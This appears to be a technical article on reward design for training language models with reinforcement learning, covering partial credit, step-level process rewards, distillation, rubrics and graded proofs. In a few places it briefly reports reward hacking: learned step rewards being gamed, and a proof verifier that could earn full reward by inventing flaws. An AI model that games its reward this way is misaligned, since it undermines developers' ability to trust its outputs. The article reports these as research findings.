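The first is that Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of the problems, so the binary reward worked from the beginning, and the easier problems could act as a curriculum for the harder ones. On HAS, the binary reward had nothing to reinforce until the warm-up had taken effect.

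HAS puzzles can also all be solved with one method, writing a program that keeps searching after a mismatch, so a few successes on some puzzles help a model solve the rest. Contest problems need many different algorithms, and learning to solve one may do little for another.

The third reason is that the pass rate probably tracks progress better on HAS. To see what it has to track, let y* be a correct answer that the model almost never gives. A small policy-gradient update on scores s_i for failed attempts y_i changes the log-probability of y* by approximately

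η × average of (s_i − s̄) × k(y_i, y*)

Here η is the learning rate and s̄ is the average score. The dot product of the two answers' gradients, k(y_i, y*), measures how much making y_i more likely also makes y* more likely. The average is therefore the covariance between score and k. Partial credit helps if reinforcing higher-scoring attempts tends to raise the probability of a full solution more than reinforcing lower-scoring ones does.

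Take the grid problem from Li and colleagues, in which a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests. Suppose its k is 0.1, and that a more promising program passes 30% and has a k of 0.6. The average score is 0.57, so the result is

(0.27 × 0.1 − 0.27 × 0.6) / 2 = −0.07

With these values, the update makes the correct program less likely, even though the scores accurately report how many tests each program passed.

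On HAS, a program that correctly handles one more kind of mismatch gives the right result on more tapes and is closer to a full solution. PREPEND, another Manufactoria family, lacks this connection. In a typical puzzle, the program must put BR at the beginning of a tape, but programs can add colours only at the end. One solution is to add a yellow marker followed by BR, move the original colours one by one from the front to the end, and stop at the marker. A program that just adds BR at the end gives the right result only for an empty tape or one made up of repeated BRs, and small improvements to it don't lead to the marker solution. When Sun and colleagues tried the pass-rate warm-up on PREPEND, the pass rate rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution.

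Even a score that tracks progress well can hinder learning near the end. In the quotation task, a version of Qwen3-1.7B that had already been trained towards the line produced an exact copy less often with the edit-distance reward than with the sparse one. A single wrong character lowers the edit-distance reward by only 1/68 but reduces the sparse reward to zero, so a nearly perfect model gains little edit-distance reward by correcting its last mistake. Switching to a sparse binary reward after the warm-up, as in DELTA, restores the full penalty once the model can sometimes succeed.

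## Is it worth grading every step of an answer?

Grading each step can make an update more useful, but producing the grades often takes more work than it saves. When Singh and colleagues compared step rewards with final-answer rewards at equal training time, no step reward was clearly better. Distillation, in which a stronger model scores every token the learner writes, can take far less compute than reinforcement learning, but only if a suitable teacher already exists.

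### Step labels from people

A process reward model predicts how good each step of an answer is. Training one requires examples of scored steps, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to provide for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition-level mathematics problems, with one step per line. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the training used their labels up to the first mistake.

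The training set contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers favoured solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, therefore scores 0.60. When the reward model selected the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem, its choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final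 answers.

These results show that step labels help select good answers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, where the reward model would have to score answers that keep changing in response to its own scores.

### Step values from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labellers with sampling. A model completes a partial solution several times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer estimates the value of that point in the solution.

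One problem in Lightman and colleagues' study is to find the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. Suppose a model solves it in three steps, and four continuations from each point give values of 0.25 at the start, 0.75 after step 1 and 0.5 after step 2.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
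| 2. Start trying whole numbers from 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Reach x = 14, the right answer | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |

Each step's credit is the change in value. Step 2 contains no mistake, but it gets negative credit because trying numbers one by one is less likely to succeed than solving the equation. If step 3 had ended in a wrong answer, its credit would have been −0.50, and step 1 would still have earned +0.50.

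The three credits add up to 0.75, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.25. With a group average of 0.25, GRPO would instead give every step the full 0.75, before dividing by the standard deviation.

Four continuations are too few to make any single credit reliable. The standard error of step 2's −0.25 is about 0.33, and nine continuations would only reduce it to 0.22. The errors in step credits average out over many attempts, as those in a single final score do, but they are smaller to begin with.

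Math-Shepherd used these values as labels for a process reward model. Its "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does. The researchers trained on hard labels from eight continuations. Hard labels fit easily into standard training software but don't record how often the continuations succeed. In the example, steps 1 and 2 would both get a 1. A step from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time would also get a 1 about a third of the time.

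Math-Shepherd trained models using PPO, with a reward after each step. Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward came from a model that scored only whole answers. On MATH, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with whole-answer scoring.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, dropped the reward model and sampled nine fresh continuations from each step throughout training. They used these samples to replace the estimates that PPO's value network is supposed to supply. Judged against a reference of 256 continuations per step, the network was close to chance for most of training at picking the best of five possible next steps.

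The extra sampling made each training iteration take up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds of the time for the larger one, because it needed far fewer updates.

### Progress measured by another model

Grading each step by sampling continuations from the policy itself can reduce noise, but it doesn't change the direction of the average update. Averaged over enough attempts, the final reward already gives each step its advantage, so adding the same advantage again only makes the update larger.

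Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measured progress with a "prover", a different policy that completes the partial solutions. Each step's score is the change in the prover's chance of success, and training adds this to the final reward. One kind of prover makes K attempts with the original policy and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability

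1 − (1 − q)^K

Suppose the policy's chance of solving a hard problem is 2% at the start, 10% after step 1 and 5% after step 2.

| Prover | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Credit for step 1 | Credit for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.19 | +0.27 | −0.16 |
| Best of 1,000 attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

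The best-of-4 prover roughly triples the difference between the two steps. The best-of-1,000 prover succeeds from any point in an answer, so its success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The same is true of a prover that always fails.

In experiments with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, step rewards of this kind raised accuracy more than 7 points above training on outcome rewards alone. They also reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations, not counting the continuations needed to train the model that predicted the prover's progress. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, which supports the idea that a stronger prover isn't always better. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to choose a good prover automatically as the policy improves. Prakash and Buvanesh's failure with strong provers on path-finding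 puzzles suggests that this is also a problem in practice.

### Step rewards from final results alone

Implicit process rewards need neither step labels nor continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward for a whole answer y as

log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_φ is a language model in training as a reward model and π_ref is a fixed reference model. Training raises this ratio for correct answers and lowers it for incorrect ones. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the reward automatically splits into a score for each token or step.

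Suppose the reward model makes three steps 2, 0.5 and 3 times as likely as the reference model does. Their scores are log 2 = 0.69, log 0.5 = −0.69 and log 3 = 1.10, which add up to 1.10. The training label applies only to the total, so the model can learn which steps deserve the credit only by seeing similar steps in many correct and incorrect answers.

In the study's experiments, adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement, so the final results seem to have contained most of the useful information in those labels.

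PRIME applies this idea during reinforcement learning. It updates the reward model on each new batch of answers, using only whether each answer was correct, and combines the token scores with the final reward (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). This requires training a second model, but no extra sampling. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes another method that works without step labels, FreePRM, which guesses them from whether the final answer was correct.

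Singh and colleagues tested a simplified implicit reward that compared the policy with its starting version. After they removed the part of the update that reweighting whole answers could have produced, the rest had no measurable alignment with the direction that would improve accuracy (cosine similarity −0.01). They didn't test a separately trained reward model like PRIME's, so this result doesn't settle whether PRIME works.

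### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

By late 2024, step rewards had produced mixed results. Setlur and colleagues noted that earlier process reward models trained on automatic labels had improved results by only 1–2% over outcome rewards.

DeepSeek tried a process reward model, which grades each step of an answer, early in its work on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the company's reasons: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs regular retraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the finished model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. Strong mathematical reasoning therefore didn't require a process reward model, though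 a better one might still have helped.

Recent evidence suggests that reasoning steps are hard to grade reliably. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search for documents, reason about them and answer questions. The researchers compared the labels from their usual grading model with those of a more advanced one, using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up 10% of the sample, so the last figure is uncertain. In mathematics, formal checkers may avoid this problem. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses one called Lean to label steps for a model that grades proofs written in ordinary language.

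### Line-by-line rewards for code

A line of code is easier to identify than a step of reasoning, and unit tests can check whether a partial program leads to a working one. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) used such tests in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* to find the line where a program goes wrong.

Suppose a program has five lines. The method keeps the first three and has the model write the rest up to 20 times. If any version passes every test, the method accepts those three lines and tries the first four. If all 20 versions then fail, it marks lines 4 and 5 as wrong. For a 64-line program, this binary search needs at most seven checks instead of 64. It can still mislabel a line, because a partial program that the model completes correctly 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 tries.

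The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and used it in PPO to reward each line and to initialize the value network. They weighted the line rewards ten times as heavily for programs that failed the tests as for those that passed, so that the model had little to gain from improving its line scores once a program worked. The pass rate of ByteDance's in-house model rose from 28.2% to 29.8% on LiveCodeBench, a gain of about 10 problems out of 612. On an internal set of 245 problems, it rose from 31.8% to 35.8%.

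Later work hasn't clearly shown how much of such gains comes from line-by-line credit. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) assigned rewards to individual tokens, for example by penalizing those that broke Python's grammar. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from solving 46.0% to 65.3% of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

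However, the baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so an ordinary reward might have produced much of the gain. The method also spread the unit-test reward evenly over the program, because a failed test doesn't identify the faulty line. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues call for experiments that isolate the effect of token-level rewards.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a process reward model to guide a search for tests that reveal bugs. The model's labels come from sampled continuations. When the researchers checked 450 of them by hand, they corrected 46, or about 10%.

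### Is a final result harder to learn from?

A learner doesn't necessarily need step rewards, even though they seem to contain more information than a final result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that reinforcement learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Their comparison leaves out how much computation each method needs.

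The proof assumes that the data cover good behaviour well enough, so it does not apply to cases like the lock with ten switches, where success is too rare to learn from.

A polynomial factor can still be large in practice. In the earlier credit assignment calculation, making the task ten times as long multiplied the number of attempts by about 100, which is consistent with the theorem.

Jia and colleagues also proved that if a learner has a verifier or can sample continuations, the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. This is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that some provers are useless, because the theorem concerns which policy scores best, while the experiments concern how quickly training finds it. As in potential-based shaping, the changes in a prover's chance of success always add up to the final reward minus the prover's chance at the start.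 The same final policy therefore scores best whichever prover is used, but a prover that always succeeds or always fails leaves all the credit on the last step.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any performance gap between grading every step and grading only the final answer probably comes from the algorithms. In that case, grading every step is worthwhile only if it makes training more efficient.

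### Step rewards at equal cost

Singh and colleagues tested whether grading every step helps in 1,668 training runs on six small models. They chose their hypotheses and main comparisons before running each study. All the training problems came from the MATH dataset and had numerical answers.

To compute their main step reward, they cut each answer at five points and sampled four continuations from each cut. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the 20 continuations average half the length of a full answer, so they add ten answers' worth of tokens to every answer. That explains why continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens.

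After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with the step reward than with GRPO on final answers alone. But with the same number of tokens, the step reward allowed far fewer updates and finished 14.3 points behind. The table compares this result with those of versions that use less compute, including two that used a small value model to predict success without sampling any continuations.

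| Source of step credit | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Change in the value model's prediction | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Final reward minus the value model's prediction | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The losses from sampling are smaller when runs are compared at equal training time, because hardware can generate many continuations at once and the policy doesn't train on them. With the same number of tokens, training took 0.14 hours with four continuations per cut and 0.43 hours when only final answers were graded.

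Those comparisons stopped when the faster method had used up its token budget. In another study, with answers of up to 768 tokens, the researchers gave four step-reward methods as much time as ordinary GRPO needed. The model scored 3.3 points lower than with GRPO when they sampled four continuations per cut, and 1.1 points lower when they sampled one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A version that also trained on the continuations did worst, scoring 5.2 points below GRPO.

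A method modelled on VinePPO was 1.1 points behind, which seems to conflict with the original results, but the two studies used different baselines and training methods. The original study measured VinePPO's time savings against PPO, while Singh and colleagues compared their version with GRPO, which needs less compute. The original also sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step and started from models already fine-tuned on the task.

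The main experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters, answers of at most 768 tokens and only mathematics problems. At the shorter limit of 380 tokens, 73% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's first answers were cut off, so part of what it learned was to finish within the limit. In a separate set of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no step reward beat the average gain from final-answer rewards either. None of these experiments used a reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens. Useful steps are harder to find in answers that long, and better credit could help more.

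### Choosing better problems instead

Singh and colleagues also tried using a small value model to choose which problems to train on. For each update, the model predicted the policy's success rate on 24 candidate problems. The policy then trained on the six with predictions closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random. The predictions took little computation and required no generated text.

With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Accuracy also improved on 1,543 previously unused MATH problems. Choosing eight of the 24 candidates at random gave no gain. Dynamic sampling lost 1.8 points because the answers it discarded used up part of the budget.

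The other four models showed no significant gain on the same range of problems. Problems with a success rate near 50% give more groups with both successes and failures, but the share of such groups rose by 8 to 19 points in every setting, whether or not accuracy improved. This increase alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gains.

The difficulty of the candidate problems predicted whether selection helped. Choosing problems with a predicted success rate nearest 50% helped when the model failed most of the candidates, where the rule moves training towards easier problems. The same rule moves training towards harder problems if the model solves most of the candidates. Five of six tests planned in advance were consistent with this account. In the two most direct tests, the researchers aimed for a predicted success rate of 25% instead, and the gains disappeared.

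The benefit was mainly faster learning. The two models reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, but when Qwen3-0.6B was trained for twice as long, the lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling ordinary GRPO's learning rate on that model worked as well as choosing the problems.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation provides a score for every token without sampling continuations. The student, the model in training, writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* popularized in October 2025, the reward for a token is

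log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher assigns it 0.1, the reward is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. If the student's probability is 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.8 instead, the reward is +1.39. The negative of the average reward is the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, but the right answer was 0 because the cubes melt. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the reasoning before it.

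The teacher needs only one pass over the finished text, which costs much less than generating new text. Thinking Machines Lab cites these figures from the developers of Qwen3, for a model that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

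In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on the same competition from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. Extrapolating from a trend, it estimates that reaching 70% by imitating more of a teacher's solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute.

In a more controlled comparison, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with 70 updates of reinforcement learning, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the same level in fewer than ten updates. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so in total it used 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning.

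This measures how much training it takes to copy a skill that reinforcement learning had found. The teacher would not have existed without the 70 updates, so distillation didn't reduce the training needed to discover the skill. It does save training for a developer who has a strong model and wants a smaller one, or who wants to combine several specialized models. A student that trains on verified results can surpass its teacher, but the distillation reward is highest when the student matches the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes.

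In distillation, the student learns from tokens it writes itself, so a useful step it never writes gets no score. Thinking Machines Lab therefore usually starts with ordinary training on examples, which makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher would.

Scoring one token at a time is brittle on long tasks, according to *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, a study discussed in the blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026). In the usual version of this method, each token's score doesn't reflect that token's effect on everything that follows.

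### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is another version of the same model, or the same model with extra information in its prompt. Suppose the model working on the fraction problem starts trying whole numbers, a choice it gave a probability of 0.5. With a worked solution in its prompt, it might give that choice a probability of only 0.2. The reward for that choice would then be log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, computed without a stronger model.

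Distillation from an earlier version of a model can also restore skills that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and general chats. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. After distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, the instruction-following score recovered to 83% and the document score rose to 41%.

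By 2026, self-distillation was practical for fairly large models on modest hardware. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The student learned to reason more briefly, as its teacher did, and kept its performance without any reward for correct answers. The aim was to transfer a style of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that self-distillation can teach a model to solve new problems.

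Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues say that SDPO, a self-distillation method from 2026, gives finer feedback on code than a single score does, but that it takes a lot of computation and works well only with very large models. A small model may not be able to make good use of the extra information, and its scores as a teacher would then be little better than its guesses as a student.

Extra information could also make the scores misleading, because a model that has seen the solution may give a low probability to a check or exploratory step it would need to find the solution itself. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues consider it an open question when token-by-token scores help or harm, and what information the teacher should see in self-distillation.

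## How are tasks without a natural score graded?

When a task has no test suite, proof checker or running score, designers can build a graded score from a list of criteria, a known solution, a measurement, a series of milestones or a learned model. Such scores often improve training, and some of the largest gains come from milestones that a simulator can track with almost no extra effort. Partial credit isn't always necessary, though. One system reached gold-medal level in olympiad mathematics after training on pass-or-fail grades for written proofs.

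### Weighted rubrics

A rubric divides a good answer into criteria that a language model can check one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. The reward for answer y to question x is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

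Suppose someone asks a model what to take for a sudden, very severe headache, and the rubric has five criteria. The model meets each criterion j independently with probability p_j, and each probability is controlled by its own adjustable number. The gradient for criterion j is then its share of the total weight times p_j(1 − p_j).

| Criterion | Weight | Current success rate | Gradient, equal weights | Gradient, these weights |
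|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get emergency care | 1.0 | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Lists warning signs, such as a stiff neck | 0.7 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| Explains that the cause may be bleeding | 0.7 | 20% | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | 60% | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | 80% | 0.032 | 0.040 |

The model learns fastest to list warning signs. With the weights applied, plain language drops from second place to fourth, but emergency care still doesn't come first because only one answer in 20 mentions it. Emergency care would need a weight of about 3.7 for its gradient to match the one for warning signs. Once half the answers mention emergency care, its gradient at the original weight rises to 0.069, the largest of the five.

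A weighted sum also lets minor criteria make up for a major one. An answer that lists warning signs in plain language and avoids aspirin scores 0.53 without mentioning emergency care. An answer that recommends emergency care and avoids aspirin but meets no other criterion gets the same score.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

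| Basis for the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. In the study's main experiments, criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise.

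GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also graded the main test results, so some of the gains may reflect that model's biases. But training on science rubrics also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions whose correct answers don't depend on a judge. The relative improvement over training on the plain rating was up to 7%.

### Rubrics that change during training

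A criterion stops providing a signal once every attempt meets it. *RARE* (2026) tracked when each of its original criteria first gave full credit to all eight attempts in a group, and found that more criteria reached this point as training went on. In a controlled test, two copies of a model trained from the same checkpoint for 20 updates, one with the original rubric and one with a rubric revised based on recent attempts. The copy with the revised rubric finished with higher scores in all three comparisons.

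*MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight towards groups of criteria that the model often fails, which in the headache example would favour emergency care. According to *EvoRubrics* (2026), OnlineRubrics adds new criteria during training, while RuscaRL keeps the rubric fixed but includes some of its criteria in the model's prompt. Putting them there could make the rare emergency advice common enough to reinforce. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy.

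*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one grading criterion and adds another every 100 updates. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. A frozen copy of the original model compares the answers in pairs, and an answer's score on a criterion is the share of the other answers it beats. An answer that beats five of seven others scores 0.71.

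Pairwise comparison can distinguish between answers that would all earn full marks on a checklist. It requires more judgments, because a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, and the judge has to compare each pair on every criterion.

In creative writing, human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, a writing test with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%. The fixed-rubric training also used absolute scores, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding criteria gradually from the effect of judging in pairs.

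### Proofs in ordinary language

Lean can't check a proof written in ordinary language, so a language model has to grade it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses three marks: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap.

The researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had marked. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's, so it could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the mark, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. The second model's average score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks remained as accurate as before.

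The model that writes proofs also has to mark its own work. Its reward, if it follows the required format, is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

where s is the verifier's mark, s′ is the model's own mark and m is the quality of its self-assessment. The table assumes that m is 1.

| Proof | Verifier's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
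| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal error | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A group in which every proof has a fatal error can therefore still produce an update, because the model reports the error in some attempts and not in others. That update directly improves only the model's judgement of its work, but it indirectly helps with proofs, since a model that detects its mistakes can try to correct them before it finishes.

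The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results also relied on a large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA reused the three marks but dropped the reward for self-assessment, so the reward is just the proof's mark. The researchers kept only problems that the model had solved in one to three of four attempts, so that both successes and failures were likely from the start. The judge ran on 16 of the 272 computing nodes used for training, or about 6%.

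Their system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It combined three versions of the model, only one of which had this reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about the reward. The official score also provides a check on model graders, which gave the submitted proofs about 32 points. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point for each problem.

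In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, SU-01, without half marks. SU-01 has 30 billion parameters, and DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each of its complete proofs as either 0 or 1 during training. When fewer than half the proofs of a problem passed, the researchers had the model find and repair the faults in its failed attempts. They also saved rare successes and reused them later. With extra computation at test time, SU-01 scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO problems, that year's gold-medal threshold.

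None of these results isolates the value of half marks, because the models, training data and search methods all differed. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model with the same judge, one with half marks and the other with those marks rounded down to zero.

### Similarity to a known solution

A known solution can provide a score without a judge, as edit distance did in the film-quotation task. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, applied this idea to software faults. The model reads a report of a fault and the relevant files, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A badly formatted answer gets −1. Any other answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the patch that developers had accepted, calculated with a standard Python function:

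similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of characters in the matching stretches of text, and T is the combined length of the two texts.

The score measures the code's wording, not its behaviour. Suppose a function should accept any x up to and including a limit, and the developers' fix is `return x <= limit`.

| Proposed line | Correct? | Matching characters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return x == limit` | No | 16 of 17 | 0.94 |
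| `return limit >= x` | Yes | 12 of 17 | 0.71 |

The wrong line scores higher because it differs from the developers' fix by one character. The correct line has the same effect as the fix but puts the terms in a different order. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage such alternatives.

Training this way doesn't require running the code, which can be slow and difficult to set up for real projects, so it could draw on about 11 million past code changes. Given the right files and one attempt, the 70-billion-parameter model repaired 34.8% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A version trained on example solutions repaired 29.6%.

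They also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match with the developers' patch and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. The average reward was still about zero at the end of training, and the model repaired fewer faults. Similarity is therefore better than a reward the model almost never earns, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would beat a binary reward for passing the project's tests, which would accept any working fix.

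An exact-match reward can be enough if some of the tasks are easy. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained models to put pieces of a document back in order. Partial credit for a partly correct order worked much better than exact match for a Qwen model, but the two worked about equally well for a Llama model. The tasks had two, four, six or eight pieces. A random guess is right half the time with two pieces but only once in 40,320 tries with eight, so the Llama model could have succeeded often enough on the short tasks to start learning.

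### When a better score is the goal

For some tasks, the designer wants to improve a measurable quantity, such as a program's running time or a proof's length. Shortening a proof by 30% is useful even if an even shorter one exists, whereas a program that passes only 30% of its tests may be useless.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model to shorten proofs in Lean. If the original proof x has |x| tokens and the new proof y has |y|, the reward is

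(|x| − |y|) / |x|

provided that Lean accepts y and it is no longer than x. Otherwise the reward is 0. Cutting a proof from 300 tokens to 210 earns 0.3, and an invalid proof earns nothing, however short it is.

The model first learned by imitating its own best simplifications for two rounds. The researchers then compared a third round of imitation with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average reduction in proof length, taking the shortest valid proof from either one attempt or 32.

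| Training | MiniF2F, 1 attempt | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of imitation | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Third round of imitation | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning did much better than imitation with one attempt, but imitation did better with 32 attempts. Even with a graded reward, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but its attempts less varied, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments with binary rewards.

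Repeatedly shortening the same proof worked best. With the model trained by imitation, this reduced the average MiniF2F proof from 334 tokens to 75. Shorter proofs were often faster to check too, and 28% ran at least 1.5 times as fast as the originals.

Running time can serve as a reward in the same way. A program that takes 1.5 seconds instead of 2 would get a reward of 0.25, as long as its results are still correct. Unlike proof length, running time varies between measurements. If all the programs in a group are equally fast, GRPO still divides these random differences by their standard deviation, which makes the advantages as large as those from real differences in speed. Repeating each measurement reduces the noise but takes more compute.

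Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses measured scores to guide a search rather than to train a model. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. In one search for ways to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible, AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice.

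### Milestones in long tasks

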